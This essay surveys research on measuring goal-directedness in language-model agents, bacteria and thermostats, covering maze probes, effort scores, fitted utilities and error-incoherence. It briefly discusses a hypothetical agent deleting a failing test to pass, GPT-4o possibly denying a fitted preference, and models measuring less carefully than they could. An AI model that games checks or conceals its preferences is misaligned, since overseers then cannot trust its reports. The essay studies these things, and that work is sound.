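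In a full maze, one move is right at each square and three are wrong. An observer who gives the right move a probability of 0.666 and splits the rest evenly needs about 1.45 bits a move, about half a bit less than the 2 bits needed for a blind guess. But in a corridor with two ways out, an observer who assumes only that the agent won't walk into walls needs just 1 bit. If the agent is right just as often there and all its mistakes are steps in the wrong direction, an observer who knows the goal needs 0.92 bits, which is hardly better. As with the triangle and its balloon, the goal can predict moves better than the rule "step towards the goal square" only where walls force a detour, and the agent also makes more mistakes there.

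Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. The assigned goal predicts this, because turning a grid does not change which routes are shortest. But the test could miss a fixed habit, such as a preference for moving up. If the original grids had no preferred direction, this habit would help as often as it hurt both before and after the turn, so the averages would agree anyway.

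They learned more by adding a key:

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Moves on a shortest route | Runs that took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When the agent needed the key, it always fetched it and reached the goal, so it can pursue a means to an end. When the key was useless, the agent still took it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

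The assigned goal predicts 97.2 per cent of the moves in that second grid, but it doesn't help predict which wrong moves make up the rest. Suppose that one of the three wrong moves at each square leads towards the key. An observer who knows only the goal needs 1.58 bits on average to learn which mistake the agent made. If she also knows about the pull of the key, she needs 1.06. This saves about half a bit per mistake, but only about 0.015 bits per move, because mistakes are rare. The assigned goal is therefore by far the better guide to the agent's next move, although the pull of the key is more useful for predicting which mistake it will make.

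Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent is drawn to keys because of its training, since in games a key usually means progress. This is a design-stance explanation. Alternatively, the agent might want keys for their own sake, or believe that a door may turn up. All three accounts fit the 75 per cent figure, but they lead to different predictions on new grids. If the attraction comes from games, a treasure chest should also attract the agent, and the key symbol should stop attracting it when the prompt calls it a pebble. If the agent expects a door, telling it that there isn't one should end the detours.

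### Looking for the map inside

Some of the agent's mistakes may be sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small separate programs that use the numbers active inside the model to predict whether a given square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The more accurate kind of probe classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly. On average it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

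The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than neglect of the goal. But an observer who never looks inside the model can predict its moves better from the real grid and the assigned goal than from the decoded map and that goal. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of the agent's moves were best on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map.

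Arghal and colleagues suspect that they lost information by making the probe name a single position for the agent and for the goal. When they accepted any move that was best for one of the probe's top three, five or ten guesses, the decoded maps covered more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. A looser standard always covers more moves, though, and picking out one guess in ten takes 3.3 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to state the move itself.

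Another probe predicted the agent's upcoming moves from the model's internal state. Its accuracy on the next move was 41.5 per cent before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves in the correct order 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's internal state carries some information about a plan.

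A probe may read information that the model does not use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, including that it typically helps to produce the system's output. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once. They have therefore shown that a probe can read a map of the grid from the model, but not yet that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

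### Able but unwilling

Everitt and colleagues, whose measure separates effort from ability, define a model's goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (best score within the model's abilities − random score).

A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In their simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest of five make one of 17.5. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors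 of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose this builder averages 17.3 centimetres and the model averages 16.8. The model's goal-directedness is 1.8/2.3, or 0.78. (The last two heights are invented.)

The study tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, two of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them, a difference of about a tenth of the typical error. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any.

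An observer who assumes that a model wants the tallest tower, and who knows how well it can measure, will therefore predict too many measurements. She also needs to know how hard the model tries. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, including one that added random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The order was also much the same when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a falling tower. A model's score on one task thus helps to predict how it will do on another, so the observer doesn't have to choose a new level of effort to fit each result.

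Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with patient measuring. They compare this to a person who weighs a task against the wish to save energy. On this account, the models pursue more than one goal, and the score measures only their pursuit of the one in the prompt.

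### Preferences nobody assigned

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, with A or B as the only allowed answers. They asked each question several times and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model chose each outcome.

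They then fitted a utility function. It represents each outcome by a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and it predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (mean of *x* − mean of *y*) / √(variance of *x* + variance of *y*) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

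This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because the utility function describes choices among 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes with only 1,000 numbers. It also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit it, more accurately for larger models. A model that answered at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. The larger models' utility functions also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text, so part of the pattern may have a design explanation as well.

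In their most striking result, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did this by fitting a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the value the model placed on saving *N* lives in each country. They add that GPT-4o may deny having this preference if asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for the same eleven countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it had to choose a side, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

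The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the fitted curves, *N*₁ lives in one country are worth *N*₂ in another when *N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*), if both countries have the same *a*. To use invented figures, if *a* is 0.1, the *b*s differ by 0.23 and the variances are ½, the exchange rate is ten to one, but the model would choose the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. When *a* is small, even a slight preference produces an extreme exchange rate, and it is reasonable to report a slight preference as "no preference".

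Khan and colleagues also found instability when they put survey questions to GPT-4o and four other models of its time. Changing only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. In another test, models compared versions of the same job application that differed in cultural tone, and some of their preferences changed sharply when they had to give reasons first.

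A utility function fitted to forced choices predicts other forced choices well, but it may not predict answers to other kinds of question. The best evidence that it does comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models only wrote what they would do, so the test doesn't show whether fitted utilities predict their actions.

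### Wrong in one way or in many

If an agent has a goal that its makers didn't intend, an observer who knows that goal should be able to predict its failures, but no goal will predict failures that differ every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much models fail in each way. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

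The table shows this calculation for a question with four options, of which A is correct. It uses squared error, one of three versions they tried. The chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0, and the error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, C half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
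| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance (inconsistency across attempts) rather than bias (consistent error). Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that took longer than usual varied more but were about as accurate overall. Larger Qwen3 models had less error of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest they were as scattered as those of smaller models or more so, though this last trend was noisy.

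Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing difficult tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, inferred goals would be much less useful for predicting failures. But bias, as they measure it, need not come from a wrong goal, since a model that always answers C may simply have learned a false fact. A wrong goal can also show up as variance. In the second row of the table, every mistake is a C, yet half of the error counts as variance because the model makes the mistake only some of the time. An agent that reached the same bad end by a different route each time would also look inconsistent to anyone who scored the routes. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had clear targets, and that they would expect bias to dominate where the training itself rewards the wrong thing.

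### One goal, two predictions

An observer who knows an agent's goal exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because she also needs to know its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for an idealised agent in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The agent always takes the best action according to its model of the world, and it is right about what its actions do in the setting where it was trained.

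Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the disease that agree on everything anyone could have observed in training:

| Chance of recovery | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
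|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

In training, an agent with either model chooses treatment 1. With the new patients, an agent with the second model switches to treatment 0. The observer knows the goal and has the complete record, but she still can't tell which treatment the agent will choose.

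Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can rule out a choice the agent might make in a new situation. This is easier if the situation was common in training, or if she has watched the agent in several settings. If she knows only that something about the setting has changed, she can't rule out any choice. Prediction is harder still if the agent pursues something that only correlates with recovery. Language models are further from the ideal than the agent in the proof, so an observer has less basis for predicting what they will do. An observer who can reproduce the new setting and run a copy of the agent in it avoids these problems.

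### Motives before and after the fact

Explaining an agent's behaviour after the fact is easier than predicting it. Everitt and colleagues noticed that some models performed well when they had to build a tower at the end of a longer task, but measured carelessly when the measuring came at the beginning. They asked whether the models become less impatient towards the end. So far, this explanation has only been fitted to a result they already had, like Arghal and colleagues' account of the key. It would yield a prediction if someone moved the measuring to the end of a task and said beforehand that the models would take more measurements.

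Suppose an agent assigned to repair a program deletes a test that the program keeps failing. An investigator reading the log may conclude that the agent wanted to pass at any cost, or that it thought the test was out of date. Either motive makes the deletion rational, but she could easily have fitted either one to whatever else the agent had done. To choose between them, she has to use each to predict what the agent will do in a new run, such as one where she tells it in the prompt that the test is correct.

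She should also repeat the original run. Suppose the agent deletes the test once in 20 runs. An observer who thinks the agent has a settled wish to cheat, and so gives deletion a probability of 0.9 on each run, needs about 63 bits to record the 20 outcomes. An observer who knows only that deletion happens about once in 20 runs needs about 6 bits. The frequency predicts the next run far better than the motive does, but a motive can still be worth looking for, since it may explain why the agent ever deletes the test.

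None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-OSS-20B and the Qwen3 models are small, and the larger models date from 2025 or earlier. Predictions about a current agent have to be based on new runs of that agent, especially since model size changed the results in two of the studies.

### The model or the character?

An observer who attributes a goal must also decide what has it. It could be a single chat, the weights that all chats share, or a character that the model plays. *tools agents and sycophantic things*, an essay on taking the intentional stance towards language models, starts from the natural assumption that the stance applies to a single chat, because by default nothing carries over between chats, and then questions that assumption.

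Mazeika and colleagues give a reason not to attribute every preference to the weights. For comparison with their models, they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer as each of more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted a utility function to each set of answers. The same weights thus produced dozens of utility functions. The preferences they report for a model without such a prompt belong to whatever character it plays by default.

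Knowledge of the people a model imitates can be a poor guide to what it will write. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer a survey as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers differed from the human ones about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other, and still almost twice as much with prompts that a program had optimised for the purpose. Brazilians' answers, for example, would typically be closer to those of people in another country than to those of a model answering as a Brazilian.

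Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models sometimes coin a new name for a new thing. They argue that this is easier to explain if a model has beliefs, desires and intentions than if it is a cultural technology, like a library, which passes on what people have written. They appeal to interpretationism, which is close to Dennett's position and holds that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. But the coined name may mean something only in the text where it appears, so the intention behind it need not last beyond the chat.

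In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. The representations and the dispositions may belong to different entities, because training fixes the weights that produce the representations, while the prompt strongly affects how the model acts.

The grid experiment shows how an observer can attribute some goals to a single run and others to the model's weights. She should attribute the goal of reaching the square to the run, because it came from the prompt and would disappear under a different one. The agent's tendency to go toward the key is not in the prompt and appears in many separate runs, so she should attribute it to the weights. She can then expect it in the next run, whatever goal the prompt assigns, as long as a key is in view.

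## Can a thermostat, a bacterium and a language-model agent be ranked on one scale?

Knowing the goal improves an observer's predictions by about half a bit per move for the language-model agent in a full maze, and by about 0.026 bits per second for a swimming bacterium. The larger figure doesn't show that the language-model agent is more of an agent, because it is per move and measured against a blind guess, while the bacterium's is per second and measured against a forecast from the cell's overall rate of tumbling.

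No published study seems to have applied one measure to a thermostat, a bacterium and a language-model agent. *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that there is no unified framework for comparing natural, artificial and hybrid forms of cognition, and proposes placing them along several dimensions instead. A few researchers have tried to develop a single number or ranking.

### Pendulums, robots and conversations

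Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, compute one quantity for very different systems. At each step they record what a system observes (*S*), what it does (*A*) and what comes next (*S′*). Their "bi-predictability" is

*P* = MI(*S*, *A*; *S′*) / (H(*S*) + H(*A*) + H(*S′*)).

H is entropy. MI, or mutual information, is how much knowing the observation and the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. A pendulum takes no actions, so H(*A*) is zero. If each of its states exactly determined the next, and vice versa, MI would equal both H(*S*) and H(*S′*), and *P* would be ½, the highest value possible outside quantum physics. Hafez and colleagues got 0.48 for a double pendulum and 0.33 for a simulated running robot. They also computed *P* for conversations between language models, using the frequencies of word-pieces.

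The pendulum beats the robot, so *P* can't be a scale of agency. Hafez and colleagues define agency by three further conditions:

1. What the system observes doesn't fully determine what it does.
2. Its actions make a difference to what comes next.
3. Predicting the outcome from the observation and action is easier, or harder, than working back from the outcome to them.

A simple thermostat fails because the temperature determines its command. But a heater that somebody switches by tossing a coin meets all three conditions. The toss doesn't depend on the temperature, the heater warms the room, and working backwards is harder than predicting forwards, because a given temperature could have come from a cool room with the heater on or a warmer one with it off. The heater probably passes because none of the conditions requires a goal. Language models pass because they choose their words partly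 at random, and the same model would fail if its operator made it always take the most probable word.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that does involve a task. They divide the resources a random walk uses to solve a problem by the resources a biological agent uses, and take the base-10 logarithm. If a random walk needs 1,000 steps to reach some food and a cell needs 100, the cell scores 1. Like MEG, the score compares the cell with chance. It also depends heavily on the size of the problem. In a narrow channel, a random walk takes about a hundred times as long to cover ten times the distance, while a cell climbing at a steady speed takes ten times as long. Lengthening the channel tenfold therefore adds about 1 to the same cell's score.

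### Sixty things in order

Researchers can also ask people to do the ranking. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) ran an informal survey of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people sorted the list by intelligence and six sorted it by coherence. He asked those six how well one could explain each thing's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function, and how far it was from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour.

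On average, the organisms, institutions and models that were judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. Models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures thought to be equally intelligent. But the six people's coherence rankings "differ wildly", in Sohl-Dickstein's words, while the intelligence rankings were fairly similar. He presents the survey as a pilot with suggestive results.

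None of Sohl-Dickstein's four lists included a thermostat, and his question wouldn't have suited one. Raters judged how well a goal fits an entity's behaviour without comparing it with a rival explanation. By that measure a lectern should rank highest, because "it wants to stay where it is" explains everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and that we just understand fewer of the things crows do.

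He would like to replace these judgements with measurements, but he proposes different ones for living creatures and for models. For a living creature, he would estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as time or food, it devotes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. For a model, he would check how steady its performance is when the random seed or the details of the task change. Even perfect measurements of both kinds wouldn't tell us whether a crow is more coherent than a chatbot. His later work with Hägele and colleagues measured only AI models.

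### What has to match

Predictive payoff has the advantage that its unit, the bit, is the same for every system. But two savings in bits are comparable only if the observer has treated both systems alike in five respects:

1. **The variables.** Suppose a boiler has 100 power levels and its thermostat uses only the lowest and the highest. If the observer counts two options, a perfect score is 0.69 nats a decision. If she counts all 100, and the goal makes the chosen level the single best one, it is 4.6.
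2. **The rival description.** A goal that does well against a blind guess may add nothing to a simple rule.
3. **The surroundings.** No one test suits all three systems, since a thermostat can't walk through a maze. The observer could instead change each system's usual surroundings and count how often the goal still predicts correctly. But the count depends on which changes she tries. Swapping the heater for a cooler defeats the thermostat's goal completely, while a useless key distracts the language-model agent only some of the time.
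4. **The length of the record.** Longer records give more chances to save bits, and they also spread the cost of stating the goal over more choices.
5. **The charge for computing.** Someone who predicts from a goal has to solve the system's problem herself. For a thermostat, she compares two temperatures. For an agent that is repairing a program, she has to find the repair, so its goal may save a great deal if her time is free and nothing if it isn't.

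### A thousand easy choices, a hundred hard ones

Even with the same rival, the ranking can depend on whether we compare total scores or scores per decision. Suppose a controller chooses between "on" and "off" 1,000 times and always makes the best choice for its goal. MEG gives it at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision, and so at most 693 nats in total. A system that chooses perfectly among 100 options gets log 100, or 4.6 nats, per decision, so its total passes the controller's after 151 decisions.

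Suppose we watch this second system for only 100 decisions, and it picks the best option 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks uniformly at random from the other 99, which are all equally bad. Its choices have an entropy of 1.99 nats, so it scores 4.61 − 1.99 = 2.62 nats a decision.

| | Controller | System with 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions watched | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total (nats) | 693 | 262 |
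| Per decision (nats) | 0.69 | 2.62 |
| Share of the maximum | 100% | 57% |

The controller has the higher total score and the higher share of the maximum, but the other system scores higher per decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets the total as the amount of evidence that a policy isn't random. The score per decision measures how much knowing the goal helps predict the next choice. Of the three, only the share of the maximum measures how close a system is to perfect.

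The number of decisions also depends partly on the observer. If she reads the controller's output every second instead of every minute, the same 1,000 minutes contain 60,000 decisions, and the total rises from 693 to about 41,600 nats, even though the boiler has done nothing different. The total grows because, under a uniform guess, each second is an independent coin toss.

A sensible rival predicts that the boiler will probably stay as it is. If the rival uses the boiler's average switching rate of once every half-hour, predicting every switch from a goal improves on it by about 146 nats with a reading every minute and 283 with a reading every second. This better rival therefore removes most, but not all, of the inflation from more frequent readings.

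### Chance against a good rule

Changing the rival can also reverse the order of our three systems. In the table below, the goal we attribute to the thermostat includes a dislike of switching, so it predicts the boiler perfectly. The bacterium has the same invented run lengths as before. The agent's rivals are a blind guess in a full maze and the rule "don't walk into walls" in a corridor with two exits. We assume that the agent errs equally often in both settings.

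| System | What the observer predicts | Saving over chance (bits) | Saving over a good short rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Boiler on or off | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bacterium | Tumble or no tumble in a tenth of a second | 0.60 | 0 |
| Language-model agent | Next step in a maze | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The thermostat ranks first and the agent last when the intentional stance's predictions are compared with chance, but the agent ranks first and the other two tie at zero when the comparison is with a good rule. Almost all of the bacterium's 0.60-bit gain over chance comes from the fact that tumbles are rare, which anyone can find out by counting them. Attributing a goal to the bacterium seems to provide that gain only because a uniform guess expects a tumble half the time.

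The agent's lead in the last column is small, and a better rule for the corridor could erase it. But the reversal doesn't depend on the exact figures, because comparison with a rival that uses no information about the system favours the most regular system, and a thermostat is extremely regular.

### Is the score only in the eye of the beholder?

Since the observer makes all these choices, one might conclude that there is no fact about how much agency a system has. Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. A frame specifies where the system ends, which variables decide whether it causes its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They argue that each of these four choices can reasonably be made in more than one way.

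Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. One can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is best for it. A thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, since it responds to the temperature, but not if only a change in the rule counts. They call these choices arbitrary, and say that their argument is purely philosophical and that a formal proof remains to be given.

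Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett holds that two different accounts of one system's goals can both predict well, as Jones's and Brown's accounts of Ella did, so Rajcic and Søgaard think a score can't be tracking a single goal the system actually has.

Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think we can escape the problem by looking inside. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They explain that very different weights can serve the same goal. Their conclusion goes further than this result supports, because they tested only the raw weights of very simple networks. In the study that put a language model in grids, researchers looked at the model's activity instead of its weights,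 and they could read off a rough map and some of its coming moves.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system that has it. A mouse may be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow. This makes it harder to choose variables, since an observer may find nothing in the mouse that identifies its goal as cheese.

Even if nearly all of this is right, one can still hold that the score is a matter of fact once the frame is stated. A passenger asleep on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Even the order of speeds depends on the frame, because a signal post beside the line is faster than the passenger relative to the train and slower relative to the track. Similarly, anyone who calculates the controller's score from its policy,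 the two options, the goal, the 1,000 decisions and the uniform guess will get 693 nats. Two people who report 0.55 bits and 0.08 bits for the same agent needn't disagree, since they may be using different frames.

The comparison with speed fails when we try to convert between frames. Anyone who knows how fast a train is moving can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track. There is no similar way to convert a saving over chance into a saving over a rule, so each new frame needs a new measurement.

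Some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could use Dennett's idea to choose frames by how well they let us predict or explain. That would count against using chance as the rival wherever we already know a better one. It wouldn't settle whether to count by the second or by the minute, or whether to treat a language model's run or its weights as the system. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

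### The order that remains

If systems can't all be ranked on one scale, there may still be a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build one from the way systems are organised. They start from a diagram of a cell that builds and maintains itself, delete chosen relations, and order the resulting diagrams by which relations each keeps. If each of two diagrams keeps a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher.

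They also separate four conditions that people often confuse. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It has agency if it also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings. It is open-ended if it can change the range of things it can do. A thermostat and a cell can both hold a state steady, but the thermostat's standard comes from its user, while the cell's comes from what it needs to continue existing. No record of behaviour would show this difference. A language-model agent doesn't rebuild its own hardware, so it would presumably rank below a bacterium on autonomy, however well attributing a goal to it predicted its behaviour.

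*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a different minimum for agency. A system's behaviour over time must be directed, situated, constrained and revisable, whatever the system is made of. Above that minimum, agency comes in degrees. The thermostat, one of the paper's seven example systems, does not meet the minimum. The two schemes may well disagree about bacteria and language-model agents, but both place the thermostat near the bottom.

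For predictive payoff, the fairest frame available takes the best short description that anyone has found as the rival. In that frame, the three systems compare as follows:

| System | Goal | Strongest rival | Likely saving | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keep the room near 68 degrees without switching too often | "Heat from 66 to 70, then stop" | None | Goal and rule each need two numbers, and only the rule still works after somebody insulates the house | A controller that worked around its own faults might do better |
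| Bacterium | Reach food and grow fast | "Tumble less when conditions have been improving" | None on the next tumble, some on the design of its response | Tracked cells, a measured response curve and tests with pairs of sugars | Theorists chose or extended the goal after seeing results |
| Language-model agent | Reach the square named in the prompt | "Don't walk into walls" in corridors, "step towards the square" in the open | Small in mazes, unknown elsewhere | One model with about 20 billion weights, in small grids | Nobody knows its mechanism, so the rival may be too weak |

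This supports only a partial ranking. The language-model agent ranks above the thermostat because attributing a goal to it improves prediction a little over the best short rule anyone can now state, while attributing a goal to the thermostat adds nothing. The bacterium ties with the thermostat on predicting its next tumble but ranks above it on the design of its response. If we also used chance as a baseline, the thermostat would lead in one frame and trail in the other, so the agent would no longer rank above it.

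The bacterium and the agent can't be ranked against each other. Attributing a goal to the agent helps more in predicting its next choice, but biologists have spent more than half a century finding a short rule for how *E. coli* swims, while researchers have had little time to look for one that covers a language model. Before biologists understood the cell's receptors, "it seeks food" might have been the best short description of the bacterium too. If somebody finds an equally short rule for the agent's moves, the agent may score zero, as the thermostat does.
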